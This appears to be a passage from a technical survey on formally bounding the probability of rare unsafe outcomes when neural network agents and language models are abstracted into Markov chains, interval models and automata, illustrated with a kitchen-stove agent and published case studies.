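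Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound as before: related states produce sequences of labels whose total variation distance after k steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. Their proof also covers systems with uncountably many states, which suits the continuous hidden states of a network. They interpret the distance in terms of how well an observer who sees one run can guess which of two equally likely systems produced it. At a distance of 0.095, even the best observer is right only 54.8% of the time. This is a reasonable definition of similar behaviour, but it allows one system to cause a fire in 9% of runs while the other never does.

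Without a step limit, the guarantee can disappear completely. Consider an agent that waits forever and another that waits but causes a fire with probability ε at each step. The definition relates their starting states for any positive ε, although the first never causes a fire and the second eventually does with certainty. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, give a similar example and a remedy based on earlier work in control theory. If a special label marks exactly those states from which the unsafe outcome is impossible, the two probabilities of ever reaching it differ by at most

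ε × (expected number of steps until the run is decided)

Spork and colleagues show that this bound is tight. In the earlier example of the agent waiting for a job, a run takes 50,000 steps on average and the error in the table is 0.000009, so the bound is 0.45. The actual error is 0.41, while the bound from the conditioning number was 0.9. But to use the tighter bound, the engineer has to know which situations can't lead to harm. The dinner with the wrong ring lit would break this condition, because the abstraction places it among the safe endings.

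A weaker definition compares only the probabilities of moving into whole groups of states, and it can relate states that behave completely differently. For example, if 101 states have risks of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, each is nearly the same as the next, so a chain of neighbours puts the safest and the most dangerous in one group. A state that leads to the safest then counts as equivalent to one that leads to the most dangerous. Bian and Abate show that under such a definition the error in a reachability probability can reach 1 in two steps, however small the tolerance.

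The better definition avoids this by not requiring disjoint groups, so s can be related to t, and t to u, without s being related to u. But an abstraction has to assign each situation to exactly one state, so its groups must be disjoint. For finite chains, an algorithm can find all pairs related under the better definition in polynomial time, which grows with the seventh power of the number of states. Spork and colleagues prove that if the groups must be disjoint, deciding whether two states can be related is NP-complete, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

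### A tolerance on the next symbol

Weiss and colleagues faced the same problem in 2019 when extracting probabilistic automata from recurrent networks. They treat two prefixes as similar if the network's probabilities for each next symbol differ by at most a tolerance t. A chain of similar prefixes can link two very different ones, so they split groups of prefixes until every pair within a group is similar. The finished automaton should match the network to within t for every next symbol after every prefix.

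A worst-case definition of fidelity can compare conditional probabilities instead of the probabilities of whole sequences, because almost all long sequences have tiny probabilities. A sequence of 20 symbols, each with a conditional probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million. With a tolerance of 0.1, any two such sequences would count as the same even if their next symbols were completely different. Conditional probabilities don't shrink as the prefix gets longer.

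The tolerance is still absolute, so an unsafe transition with a probability below t can be missing from the automaton. The gaps also add up across symbols. With 20 symbols and a t of 0.001, the total variation distance at a step can reach 0.01, which allows an error of 63% over 100 steps. Weiss and colleagues mostly used a t of 0.1. On one benchmark language with 20 symbols, the algorithm accepted a single-state automaton whose most likely next symbol was wrong 37.6% of the time. With a t of 0.05 and a few other settings changed, it produced an automaton with 152 states that was wrong 9.3% of the time.

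The algorithm also can't check every prefix, so it looks for violations in at most 500 sampled sequences and accepts the automaton if it finds none. By the rule of three, 500 clean samples from the network show only that fewer than about 0.6% of its sequences contain a violation. The guarantee is exact for the prefixes in the algorithm's table and statistical for the rest.

### The spectral norm

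Another way to compare a network and an automaton is to arrange each one's string probabilities in a table called a Hankel matrix, with a row for every prefix, a column for every suffix, and the probability of the combined string in each entry. A weighted automaton, which generalises a probabilistic automaton by allowing any real numbers as weights, needs as many states as its table has linearly independent rows. Finding the best small automaton therefore means finding the table with few independent rows that is closest to the network's.

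The spectral norm measures the difference between two such tables by the most that the difference can stretch a vector of length one. If the norm is s, no single string's probability is wrong by more than s. For a set B of m strings, the error is at most

|P(B) − Q(B)| ≤ √m × s

This holds because the row for the empty prefix contains every string, and the length of that row in the difference table is at most s. There are usually a huge number of unsafe strings, so s has to be extremely small. With a trillion unsafe strings and an allowed error of one in a million, s can be at most 10^−12.

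The known optimal methods apply only to an alphabet with one letter. *Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata* (Balle, Lacroce and colleagues, 2021) finds the best smaller version of a given automaton. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) starts from a black-box language model instead and proves that its result approaches the optimum. For automata, *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (Lacroce, Balle and colleagues, 2023) gives a closed-form solution that can be computed in polynomial time.

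With a one-letter alphabet, strings differ only in length, so they can describe how long an agent takes to reach a particular event but not which actions led there. For an event that can happen at any of 100 steps, an s of 10^−7 would limit the error in its total probability to one in a million. The weights may also be negative, in which case the automaton is not a Markov chain and an ordinary model checker can't use it.

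### Allowing for a few bad runs

A definition between the average and the worst case can limit the ratio on almost all of the network's runs and ignore a small share of exceptions. Chen and colleagues measure that share with the coverage profile. For a given N, it is the probability, over runs from the network, that the abstraction understates a run's probability by a factor of at least N:

Cov_N = probability that P(τ)/Q(τ) ≥ N

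Knowing this for every N is the same as knowing every quantile of the log ratio, whereas the KL divergence is only its mean. To derive a bound on P(B), divide the unsafe trajectories into two parts. Where the ratio is below N, their total probability under the network is at most N × Q(B). The rest have a total probability of at most Cov_N. So

P(B) ≤ N × Q(B) + Cov_N

If Q(B) is 10^−8 and the abstraction understates the probability of only one run in a million by a factor of ten or more, P(B) is at most 1.1 × 10^−6. If it does so for one run in 100, the bound rises to about 1%. A 99% quantile is therefore too weak to bound the risk of a rare event usefully, because the share of runs it excludes must be smaller than the risk the engineer wants to rule out.

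Ignoring a few runs helps most when runs are long. The factor exp(Hh) assumes that every step has the largest error in the same direction, but errors in a typical run partly cancel. If the log ratio at each step lies between −h and h, its average over the network's choices is at most h²/2. Azuma's inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded random steps, then shows that the total stays below

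H × h²/2 + h × √(2H × ln(1/δ))

except on a share δ of the network's runs. The table uses a d of 0.001, an h of 0.01 and a δ of one in a million.

| Steps | Largest difference between P(B) and Q(B), from d | Largest understatement on any run, from h | Largest understatement on all but one run in a million, from h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 22,000 times | 5.5 times |
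| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 3 × 10^43 times | 320 times |

For 10,000 steps and a Q(B) of 10^−8, the last column puts P(B) below about 4.2 × 10^−6, while the other two columns give no useful limit.

Chen and colleagues originally developed the coverage profile to predict whether a language model can find a good answer in N attempts. In their experiments on a graph problem, the KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage didn't depend on length. The KL divergence also improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. They prove that Cov_N is at most D / ln(N/e), where D is the KL divergence over whole trajectories. With D = 0.1 and Q(B) = 10^−8, the best choice of N then limits P(B) to about 1%. This is slightly worse than the 0.8% from the two-class inequality, so coverage is useful only to someone who can measure it directly.

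They warn that coverage usually can't be measured, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the training data. They make an exception for one network learning from another whose probabilities are available. This exception can also apply to an abstraction of a language model, if the engineer can compute the network's probability for each abstract trajectory. But measuring coverage from ordinary runs takes as many runs as counting failures. Three million runs without a large understatement of probability show that Cov_N is below one in a million, and three million runs without a failure would show the same about P(B). The coverage result, however, applies to every possible unsafe set, and nobody has to recognise an unsafe run to obtain it.

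An example from Chen and colleagues shows that what counts as good coverage depends on the model's purpose. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 10^−4 and a model learns from 1,000 samples. The outcome has a 90% chance of never appearing in them. If it doesn't appear, the model gives it a probability of zero and the KL divergence is infinite. Coverage still looks good, because Cov_N is only 10^−4 for every N. Ignoring this outcome does little harm to someone who wants one good answer among many. If the outcome is a fire, the inequality above still gives the correct limit of 10^−4, but an engineer has to treat that probability as a serious risk.

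### Weighting errors by their consequences

All the definitions so far treat an error about which cupboard the agent opens in the same way as an error about whether it leaves a lit stove. An alternative is to weight each error by how much it changes the risk. As before, let v(z) be the model checker's probability of reaching the unsafe state from z. If every run ends either safe or unsafe, P(B) − Q(B) is exactly the sum, averaged over the network's runs, of

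Σ (p(z) − q(z)) × v(z)

at each step, where the sum is over the possible next states. Errors that shift probability between two states with the same v cancel.

In the stove chain with the ten-thousandfold error, the probability of overstaying is 0.002 for the agent and 0.0000002 in the abstraction. The agent reaches the state where this error applies at one dinner in 20, so the weighted error is 0.05 × 0.002, or 0.0001, which is the true difference. The bound based on the expected number of steps gives 0.002 × 5.05, or about 0.01, because it allows for the same error at every step.

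Lobel and Parr study a related quantity, the error in an agent's predicted reward, and we can treat the reward as harm. Suppose that the harm at each step is between 0 and 1 and that each step counts 1% less than the one before, so the total is at most 100. If d is 0.01, the traditional bound on the error is 99, and theirs is 49.7. They construct a case that reaches their bound exactly. Both bounds assume that all misplaced probability leads to the most harmful state, so neither bound makes use of v.

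A relative version is more useful for safety. Suppose that at every prefix

(the network's average of v after the next step) ≤ exp(h) × v(current state)

The value of v at the start is Q(B), and its average rises by at most a factor of exp(h) per step. Since v is 1 in an unsafe state, P(B) can't exceed the average after H steps, which is at most exp(Hh) × Q(B). This is the same bound as for the likelihood ratio, but the condition concerns one number per prefix instead of every transition probability. When h is zero, this condition becomes the one from Barbot and colleagues under which importance sampling gives a valid interval.

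The ten-thousandfold error violates the condition. When the agent is away from the stove, v is 0.0000002 and its average after the next step is 0.002, a factor of 10,000. The factor is 1 everywhere else. Because a run visits this situation at most once, P(B) is at most 10,000 × Q(B), or 10^−4, which is its true value. For the wrong-ring dinner, no value of h satisfies the condition. The drawback is that the engineer has to choose the unsafe set first and check the condition again for any other set.

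### Which distances a program can compute

A definition of fidelity is of limited use if nobody can compute it. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) studies this problem for recurrent language models with one hidden layer. Its results depend on whether the network is "consistent", meaning that its probabilities for all finite strings add up to one.

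For general networks with the ReLU activation function and exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton assign the same probability to every string. The proof uses a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program. The automaton gives a string of n identical letters a probability of 1/2^(n+1), and the network does the same until the program halts. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

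Therefore, no algorithm can compute any distance between such networks and automata, including the largest per-step difference d, because the distance is zero exactly when the two are equivalent. An algorithm also can't always decide whether a network gives a probability of at least c to some string that a given finite automaton accepts. This is a basic safety question if the automaton describes the unsafe strings.

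Limiting the length of the strings leaves finitely many to compare, so a program could in principle check them all. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that deciding equivalence is then EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, and they don't give a practical algorithm.

If the models are consistent, the problem becomes decidable for one distance, the largest gap in probability on any single string. To decide whether this gap exceeds c, an algorithm lists strings until both models assign a total probability of at least 1 − c to the list. Every remaining string has a probability of at most c under both models, so the gap on it can't exceed c. This works for any computable activation function. If the strings also have a maximum length, the problem is NP-hard, and the proof extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited numerical precision.

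An earlier result shows that consistency is itself undecidable for general ReLU networks. But if an agent always stops after H steps, the probabilities of its runs add up to one. The larger problem is that a small gap on every string doesn't imply a small error for a set of strings. If c is one in a million and B contains 10,000 strings, P(B) and Q(B) can differ by one percentage point.

These results rule out a general method, but an engineer may still be able to analyse a particular network. Real networks run on computers with finite memory, so the undecidability proof doesn't strictly apply to them. The hardness results are more relevant in practice, although they too concern the most difficult cases.

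### Inputs that never occur

One objection to all worst-case definitions is that the network and the abstraction will usually disagree most on nonsense inputs. A network may behave erratically after a thousand random characters, and an abstraction that doesn't reproduce this would get a very poor score even if no user ever sends such a text. Improving the score would mean adding states for inputs that don't matter.

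Weiss and colleagues faced a practical form of this problem. A recurrent network rarely learns to give an impossible symbol a probability of exactly zero, so following every possible symbol can create a large number of what they call "junk" states. In most of their experiments, the algorithm therefore doesn't add a prefix to its table if the last symbol has a probability below 0.01. The automaton keeps the symbol's probability but may continue from the most similar existing state. This cutoff is sensible for building a compact automaton, but in a safety estimate it would treat the wrong-ring dinner as junk, because the dinner starts with a choice that has a probability of 0.00002.

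The objection is correct about the set of all strings, but the engineer can choose a smaller set. Suppose that the one-sided ratio limit holds at every prefix in a chosen set, and that the network's runs leave this set with a total probability of at most δ. Then

P(B) ≤ exp(Hh) × Q(B) + δ

This gives a precise meaning to "never occurs". For a claim about a one-in-a-million event, the total probability of the excluded prefixes must be well below one in a million. Applying a threshold to each symbol doesn't ensure this, because the excluded probabilities add up. With 61 possible symbols, a threshold of 0.01 could exclude almost 60% of the probability at a single step.

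Attackers make δ harder to justify, because they can choose unusual inputs, but they don't control the network's random choices. An engineer can therefore require the limit for every possible request, while averaging over what the network does afterwards. With Cov_N(c) as the coverage for request c,

P(B given c) ≤ N × Q(B given c) + Cov_N(c)

and the worst case is the request with the largest right-hand side. This definition ignores continuations that the network almost never produces, but it doesn't assume that any request is unlikely. Running the network can provide an estimate of Cov_N(c) for one request at a time. A limit for all requests needs a proof, or a restriction on what users can send.

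## Can an abstraction come with proven bounds on its error?

An abstraction is sound if someone has proved that its computed bounds contain the network's true probability. Researchers have done this in two main ways. The first, which has worked for language models with short outputs, is to follow only the more probable trajectories and track the total probability of the rest. The second, which has worked mostly for small controllers, is to merge similar situations, as an ordinary Markov abstraction does, but record a range for each transition probability instead of a single blended value. Such bounds can cover situations that no test has reached, but most published so far are far too wide to support a claim like "less than one in a million".

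### Keeping track of discarded probability

Spieker and colleagues, who studied the language model that plans manufacturing operations, build a separate chain for each request. Every state is a text prefix. Starting from the request, their program calculates the network's probability for each possible next token. A token with a probability of at least 0.5% leads to a new state. The program keeps these probabilities as they are and sends the rest to a sink, a state that a run never leaves. It also sends a prefix there once the probability of the whole path falls below 10^−4. Two other sinks collect outputs that are unfinished after 20 steps and outputs that break the required format. PRISM then computes exact probabilities for the resulting tree.

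Let B be any set of complete, well-formed outputs, Q(B) their probability in the tree, and U the total probability in the sinks for improbable and unfinished outputs. Then

Q(B) ≤ P(B) ≤ Q(B) + U

Every output that remains in the tree is a real output of the network with its original probability, so Q(B) can't exceed P(B). Any other output in B must have gone to a sink at some step. In the worst case, everything in the first two sinks would have ended up in B, so P(B) is at most Q(B) + U. U excludes the sink for malformed outputs because no continuation can repair a malformed prefix.

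In the stove example, the program would discard the wrong ring at the first step because lighting it has a probability of only 0.00002. But it would add this 0.00002 to U, so the upper bound would still allow for the fire, whereas an abstraction that simply leaves out the wrong ring would not.

Like the worst-case bounds in the previous section, this bound holds for each request separately. The planning model accepts descriptions of parts with six features, and only 7,840 combinations are possible, so an engineer could check every possible request. This would be impossible for a model that accepts free text.

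### Two case studies

Spieker and colleagues checked eight versions of the planning model, trained on different shares of the data. The table shows five of them, with probabilities averaged over the test parts.

| Share of data used for training | Test sequences correct | Retained probability of a valid output | Probability diverted as too improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.863 |
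| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.093 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.051 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 0.026 |

Using more than 15% of the training data did not change the test score but still reduced the diverted probability. For the best version, the true average probability of a valid output must lie between 0.974 and 1.

These intervals are narrow enough to prove useful claims about common outcomes. A plan is correctly ordered if it starts with one operation that gives the part its basic shape, followed by any operations that remove material and then any surface finishing. For the version trained on 30% of the data, Spieker and colleagues proved that the plan is correctly ordered with a probability of at least 90% for 97.1% of the test parts. For the versions trained on 50% and 70%, they proved this for every test part.

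To narrow the intervals, they used a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. This method checks a coarse model, finds where the result depends on missing detail, adds detail there and checks again. Their version ranks the discarded branches by probability, expands the top five, and repeats. They tested it on 50 parts for each version of the model. After five rounds, the median diverted probability fell from 0.027 to 0.021 for the best version, from 0.048 to 0.035 for the version trained on 30%, and only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the version trained on 1%.

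Lower thresholds also helped only a little. On 200 parts, reducing the token threshold for the best version from 0.5% to 0.01% cut the diverted probability from 2.5% to 1.9%. About 1.9% remained even when the limit for whole paths was 10^−6. Spieker and colleagues call this remainder irreducible and attribute it to many valid alternatives that are each very improbable. But the program never completed these outputs, so the analysis doesn't show that they are valid. The remainder is also irreducible only in practice. A program that followed every token would discard nothing, but it might have to follow up to 53^20 sequences.

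The second study used a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as strings of characters. Its vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens, compared with 53 for the planning model, and its trees were much larger, averaging 13,150 states. RDKit, a standard chemistry program, checked whether each complete string described a possible molecule. For 90 of 200 short prompts, the tree contained at least one valid molecule. Across those 90, the total probability of complete strings averaged 0.248 and that of valid ones 0.084, so about 66% of the probability of complete strings belonged to invalid strings.

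This is a proven failure, because every string in the tree is a real output. However, the 66% applies only to the quarter of the model's probability that reached a complete string. For the whole model, the theorem bounds the average probability of a complete but impossible molecule on these prompts between 16% and 92%. Spieker and colleagues don't report enough detail about the sinks to narrow this range much.

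### When the computed risk is zero

The program is weak for claims about rare events because it diverts the trajectories those claims are about. If P(B) is below 10^−4, then so is the probability of every trajectory in B. The program therefore sends all of them to a sink, and Q(B) is zero whether P(B) is 0.00009 or exactly zero.

For every version trained on at least 10% of the data, the computed probability of a wrongly ordered plan was zero for all the test parts. Spieker and colleagues point out that such a zero doesn't prove there are no violations. Their theorem implies an upper bound on the violation probability, though they don't give one. For the best version, this bound is the diverted probability, which averages about 2.6%. It would have to be 2,600 times smaller to show that fewer than one plan in 100,000 is wrongly ordered. Expanding more branches seems unlikely to achieve this,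 because lowering the token threshold by a factor of 50 removed only about a quarter of the diverted probability.

A positive result is much more useful, because a violation that remains in the tree proves that the network can produce it and gives a lower bound on how often it will. In the version trained on 1% of the data, the program found a plan that begins with a grinding operation before any operation has shaped the part. The plan had a probability of 0.0035, and greedy decoding would never have produced it.

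The engineer can lower the upper bound in better ways than expanding more branches. The first is to prove that some diverted prefixes are harmless, as Spieker and colleagues do when they exclude malformed outputs. If the stove has no power after a certain prefix, no continuation can start a fire, and the engineer can subtract that prefix's probability from U. The second is to change the sampler. If the agent never samples tokens with a probability below 0.5%, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the tree loses nothing at that threshold, though the limit on whole paths still applies.

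The engineer can also combine the proof with sampling. Suppose that for one request, the retained outputs are all safe and U is 2.6%. The engineer then needs to sample only the diverted part, starting each run on a discarded branch chosen in proportion to its probability and letting the network continue. If all n runs are clean, the rule of three limits P(B) to 0.026 × 3/n, with 95% confidence rather than certainty. A limit of 10^−5 takes 7,800 runs instead of 300,000, because the other 97.4% is already proven safe.

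### Longer outputs

The interval widens quickly as outputs get longer. If the network gives its most likely token a probability of 95% at every step, even the most likely output has a probability below 10^−4 after 180 tokens. The program has then diverted everything, and the interval for any property runs from 0 to 1. If the most likely token has a probability of 99%, this happens after 917 tokens, and an agent can easily write more than that in one run.

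This problem begins to appear in the molecule study, where the limit of 20 steps cut off an average of 1.8% of the probability, compared with at most 0.1% in the planning study. Spieker and colleagues say they haven't tested outputs much longer than 20 tokens.

Lower thresholds can't solve this, because the number of outputs grows too fast. With 100 choices between two equally likely actions, there are 2^100 trajectories, all equally improbable. A tree has to list them separately even if the choices have nothing to do with safety. Only merging states can keep the model small over long runs, but merging also removed the ignored reminder from the abstraction. A sound method that merges states therefore has to record how different the merged situations are.

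### Ranges instead of blended probabilities

An interval Markov chain can do this. For the stove agent, suppose we can prove that in every situation grouped under "attended", the agent leaves the kitchen with a probability between 0.008 and 0.012 and turns the stove off with a probability between 0.17 and 0.21. Once away, it overstays with a probability between 0.005 and 0.02. The model checker chooses the worst permitted values, which gives

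0.012 × 0.02 / (0.012 + 0.17) = 0.0013

and the best permitted values give 0.00018. The true probability must lie between the two, even if the agent's behaviour varies from one situation to another within the same group.

This also prevents the error in the two-reminder example. The state "cooking" merges dinners with and without an ignored first reminder, so the interval for ignoring the second must run from 0 to 1. The probability of ignoring the first is 10^−3, so the upper bound for ignoring both is 10^−3 × 1, which is the correct value. The ordinary chain gave 10^−6. However, the bound for ignoring the second reminder is now 1 even when the first was not ignored and the true probability is zero. Splitting "cooking" by whether the first reminder was ignored would fix this.

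Proving the intervals for a neural network is the hard part. Bacci and Parker (2022) do this in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for controllers that take physical quantities such as position and speed as input and choose randomly among a few actions. They group the physical states into regions bounded by flat surfaces. For each region and action, an optimisation program uses the network's weights to bound the action's lowest and highest probability anywhere in the region. Another calculation, which requires an exact model of the environment, finds a region that contains every possible next state.

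The result is an interval Markov decision process, which combines probability intervals with open choices. It needs the choices because a region may contain groups of states that behave differently, and the abstraction no longer records which group the system is in. The model checker uses the worst choice and the worst probabilities at every step. Bacci and Parker prove that the resulting probability of failure within k steps is at least as high as the true one from any starting state in the region, including states that the controller would hardly ever visit. The proof gives no lower bound, so a high value could mean either a dangerous controller or a coarse abstraction. A straightforward construction gave bounds too high to be useful, so they split the regions where the uncertainty was greatest.

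*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published two years earlier, applied a simpler version to controllers that always choose the same action in the same state. The randomness came from faults that made an action happen twice with a probability of 0.2. For a pendulum with only two state variables, an abstraction covering seven time steps grew to about 225,000 states. For some starting regions, the upper bound on the probability of failure was exactly zero. Because the abstraction includes everything the system can do, the real system has no path to failure if the abstraction has none. No number of clean runs could support such a strong claim about rare events. A zero from the tree method doesn't give the same guarantee, because the method may have discarded a path to failure.

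### How tight are the proven bounds?

The bounds are much weaker when failure is possible but unlikely. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, studied small networks, loosely modelled on ACAS X, that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. They divided the possible flight situations into cells and used a verification tool to find all the advice the network could give in each cell. For every outcome, they assumed the worst advice and the worst next cell. They first tested a simplified problem in which the other aircraft descends at a fixed rate. The bounds below are for the most dangerous cell 40 seconds before the aircraft pass each other.

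| Refinement | Cells | Computing time | Proven bound on a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cells only where the network's advice changes | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| Also splitting cells whose next cells differ in risk by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| Also splitting cells where different advice changes the risk by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

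The network is the same in every row, so all of the improvement comes from a finer abstraction. For the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 after about ten days of computation on nine processor cores. Some of that bound reflects risk in the aircraft model itself, which assumes that pilots move in the wrong direction 20% of the time. In the cases that Katz and colleagues compared, the bounds were fairly close to estimates from simulation. But a bound of 6% is still far too high for an engineer who needs to prove that the risk is at most one in 100,000.

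Small amounts of looseness compound, like the ratio errors in the previous section. If the worst-case assumptions inflate the risk by 10% at every step, the bound after 40 steps is about 45 times the true value. Smaller cells reduce the inflation, but in the worst case the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. These networks have four inputs, and Katz and colleagues say that their method won't scale well to inputs such as images. A language model's internal state can contain thousands of numbers, so dividing it into cells is not practical.

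Predicates let an abstraction use fewer states. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) use a program to find them. It starts with a single predicate, whether the state is unsafe, and computes the worst-case risk in the resulting abstraction. If that risk is within the required limit, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program collects the most probable abstract paths to failure until their total probability exceeds the limit. It then checks whether the real system, controlled by the network, could follow all of these paths from one starting state. If it could, the network violates the limit. If it could not, the program adds predicates to separate situations that the abstraction had confused, and tries again.

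The abstraction provides an upper bound on the risk, and the confirmed paths provide a lower bound. The systems have finitely many states, so Vinzent and colleagues can prove that the procedure eventually ends with the right answer. They tested it on 32 small planning problems, such as stacking blocks that sometimes fall, with networks that had two hidden layers of up to 64 units each. It finished on 16 of them within 12 hours. For one network, it bounded the worst-case risk between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. Ordinary model checkers, given a description of the network as part of the system, solved only one of the 32.

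No upper bound in these tests was below 0.17, but the tests weren't aimed at rare failures. The networks failed often, and the search stopped once an interval was no wider than 0.05. Even so, improbable paths caused much of the difficulty. On eight of the problems, the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths to cover enough probability, and it ran out of time or memory on six of these. If a risk is the sum of a huge number of tiny contributions, this method also has to handle them one at a time.

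### Intervals that come from data

For systems that are too large to analyse in this way, engineers can estimate the intervals from tests. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network. They replaced the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true situation. The matrix and simple models of the aircraft and its controller together form a Markov chain that PRISM can check.

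One row of the table covers 2,101 test images in which the aircraft's heading error belongs to class 1. The network classified 2,010 of them correctly, put 91 in class 0, and put none in class 2, so the chain assigns that last error a probability of 0.0. By the rule of three, the true probability could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues recognise that such estimates can be wrong, and use the counts to calculate confidence intervals for the chain's results.

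These confidence intervals, computed from a confusion matrix, describe the average image in the test set, whereas the bounds of Katz and colleagues hold for every situation in a cell, however unusual. The intervals therefore apply only if the images in use come from the same distribution as the test set, an assumption Păsăreanu and colleagues state explicitly. An interval based on dry, sunny days would give no guarantee in heavy rain, and collecting more sunny images would narrow it without extending it to rain.

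The chain also draws errors independently at each step, so it can't represent a persistent cause, just as the earlier abstraction couldn't represent the ignored reminder. In the chain, the probability of mistaking class 1 for class 0 three times in a row is about 0.00008. But if the cause is a reflection that stays in view, the probability could be 0.043, about 500 times as high. Confidence intervals for the individual entries don't account for this difference.

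Conformal prediction, another statistical method, has similar limits. It uses calibration cases to choose a margin of error around a model's predictions, so that a new case from the same distribution falls outside the margin with probability at most α. It needs no access to the network's internals and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But with n calibration cases, it can't give a useful margin for an α below 1/(n + 1), so an α of 10^−5 requires at least 99,999 cases. The guarantee is also an average over new cases, so the failures may all occur in one dangerous situation.

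### When the interval includes zero

If a transition has never been observed, it may also be unclear whether it can happen at all. Suppose an agent does the same job every night indefinitely, and in 2,101 nights it has never gone from "normal" to "unsafe". The interval for the probability of this transition is 0 to 0.14% per night. As with the two waiting agents in the previous section, the agent never becomes unsafe if the true probability is zero and eventually does if it is positive. The bounds on the risk are therefore 0 and 1 with no time limit, but over 100 nights the upper bound is about 13%.

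Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call a model with such intervals stable if every transition either has a positive lower bound or is impossible. In the worst-case analysis, an opponent called nature chooses the uncertain probabilities. In a stable model, nature can make a transition improbable but can't remove it, so the set of possible transitions is fixed. Any question about whether something happens with probability exactly 0 or 1 therefore has the same answer as in an ordinary model. If an interval includes zero, nature can remove the transition on one visit and restore it on the next.

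A probability interval that includes zero can undermine safety arguments that rely on recovery. If a stuck agent gets help with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 at each step, it will eventually get help. If the interval is from 0 to 0.1, the probability could be zero at every step, and the agent may stay stuck forever.

Complex requirements, such as that every alarm must eventually lead to a response, also become harder to check. A model checker turns such a requirement into an automaton that follows the run, and the automaton may have to guess what will happen later. In stable models, guessing doesn't distort the result for a certain class of automata, and some questions can then be answered in time polynomial in the size of the model. In general, however, an opponent could exploit the guesses. Bahmani and colleagues show that a stronger kind of automaton is then necessary, and that the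 worst case takes exponential time. A claim about reaching an unsafe state within H steps avoids this difficulty, because the model checker can choose the worst permitted probabilities at each step.

Bahmani and colleagues say that models learned from observed transitions are naturally stable, since every observed transition has a positive probability. But such a model may be stable only because it treats every unobserved transition as impossible, as with the 0.0 in the taxiway study. This makes verification easier by excluding the rare behaviour it is meant to check. Their examples show when the assumption is justified. For a system with known linear dynamics, the equations determine which transitions exist, and the data are needed only to estimate their probabilities. For an unknown nonlinear system, a cautious construction has to include unobserved transitions, so some probability intervals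 may have a lower bound of zero.

If a language model samples from its full distribution, every token has a positive probability, so an engineer knows without any data that an unseen token is possible. But the lower bound on its probability might be only 10^−12, and whether the token leads to harm still depends on the environment.
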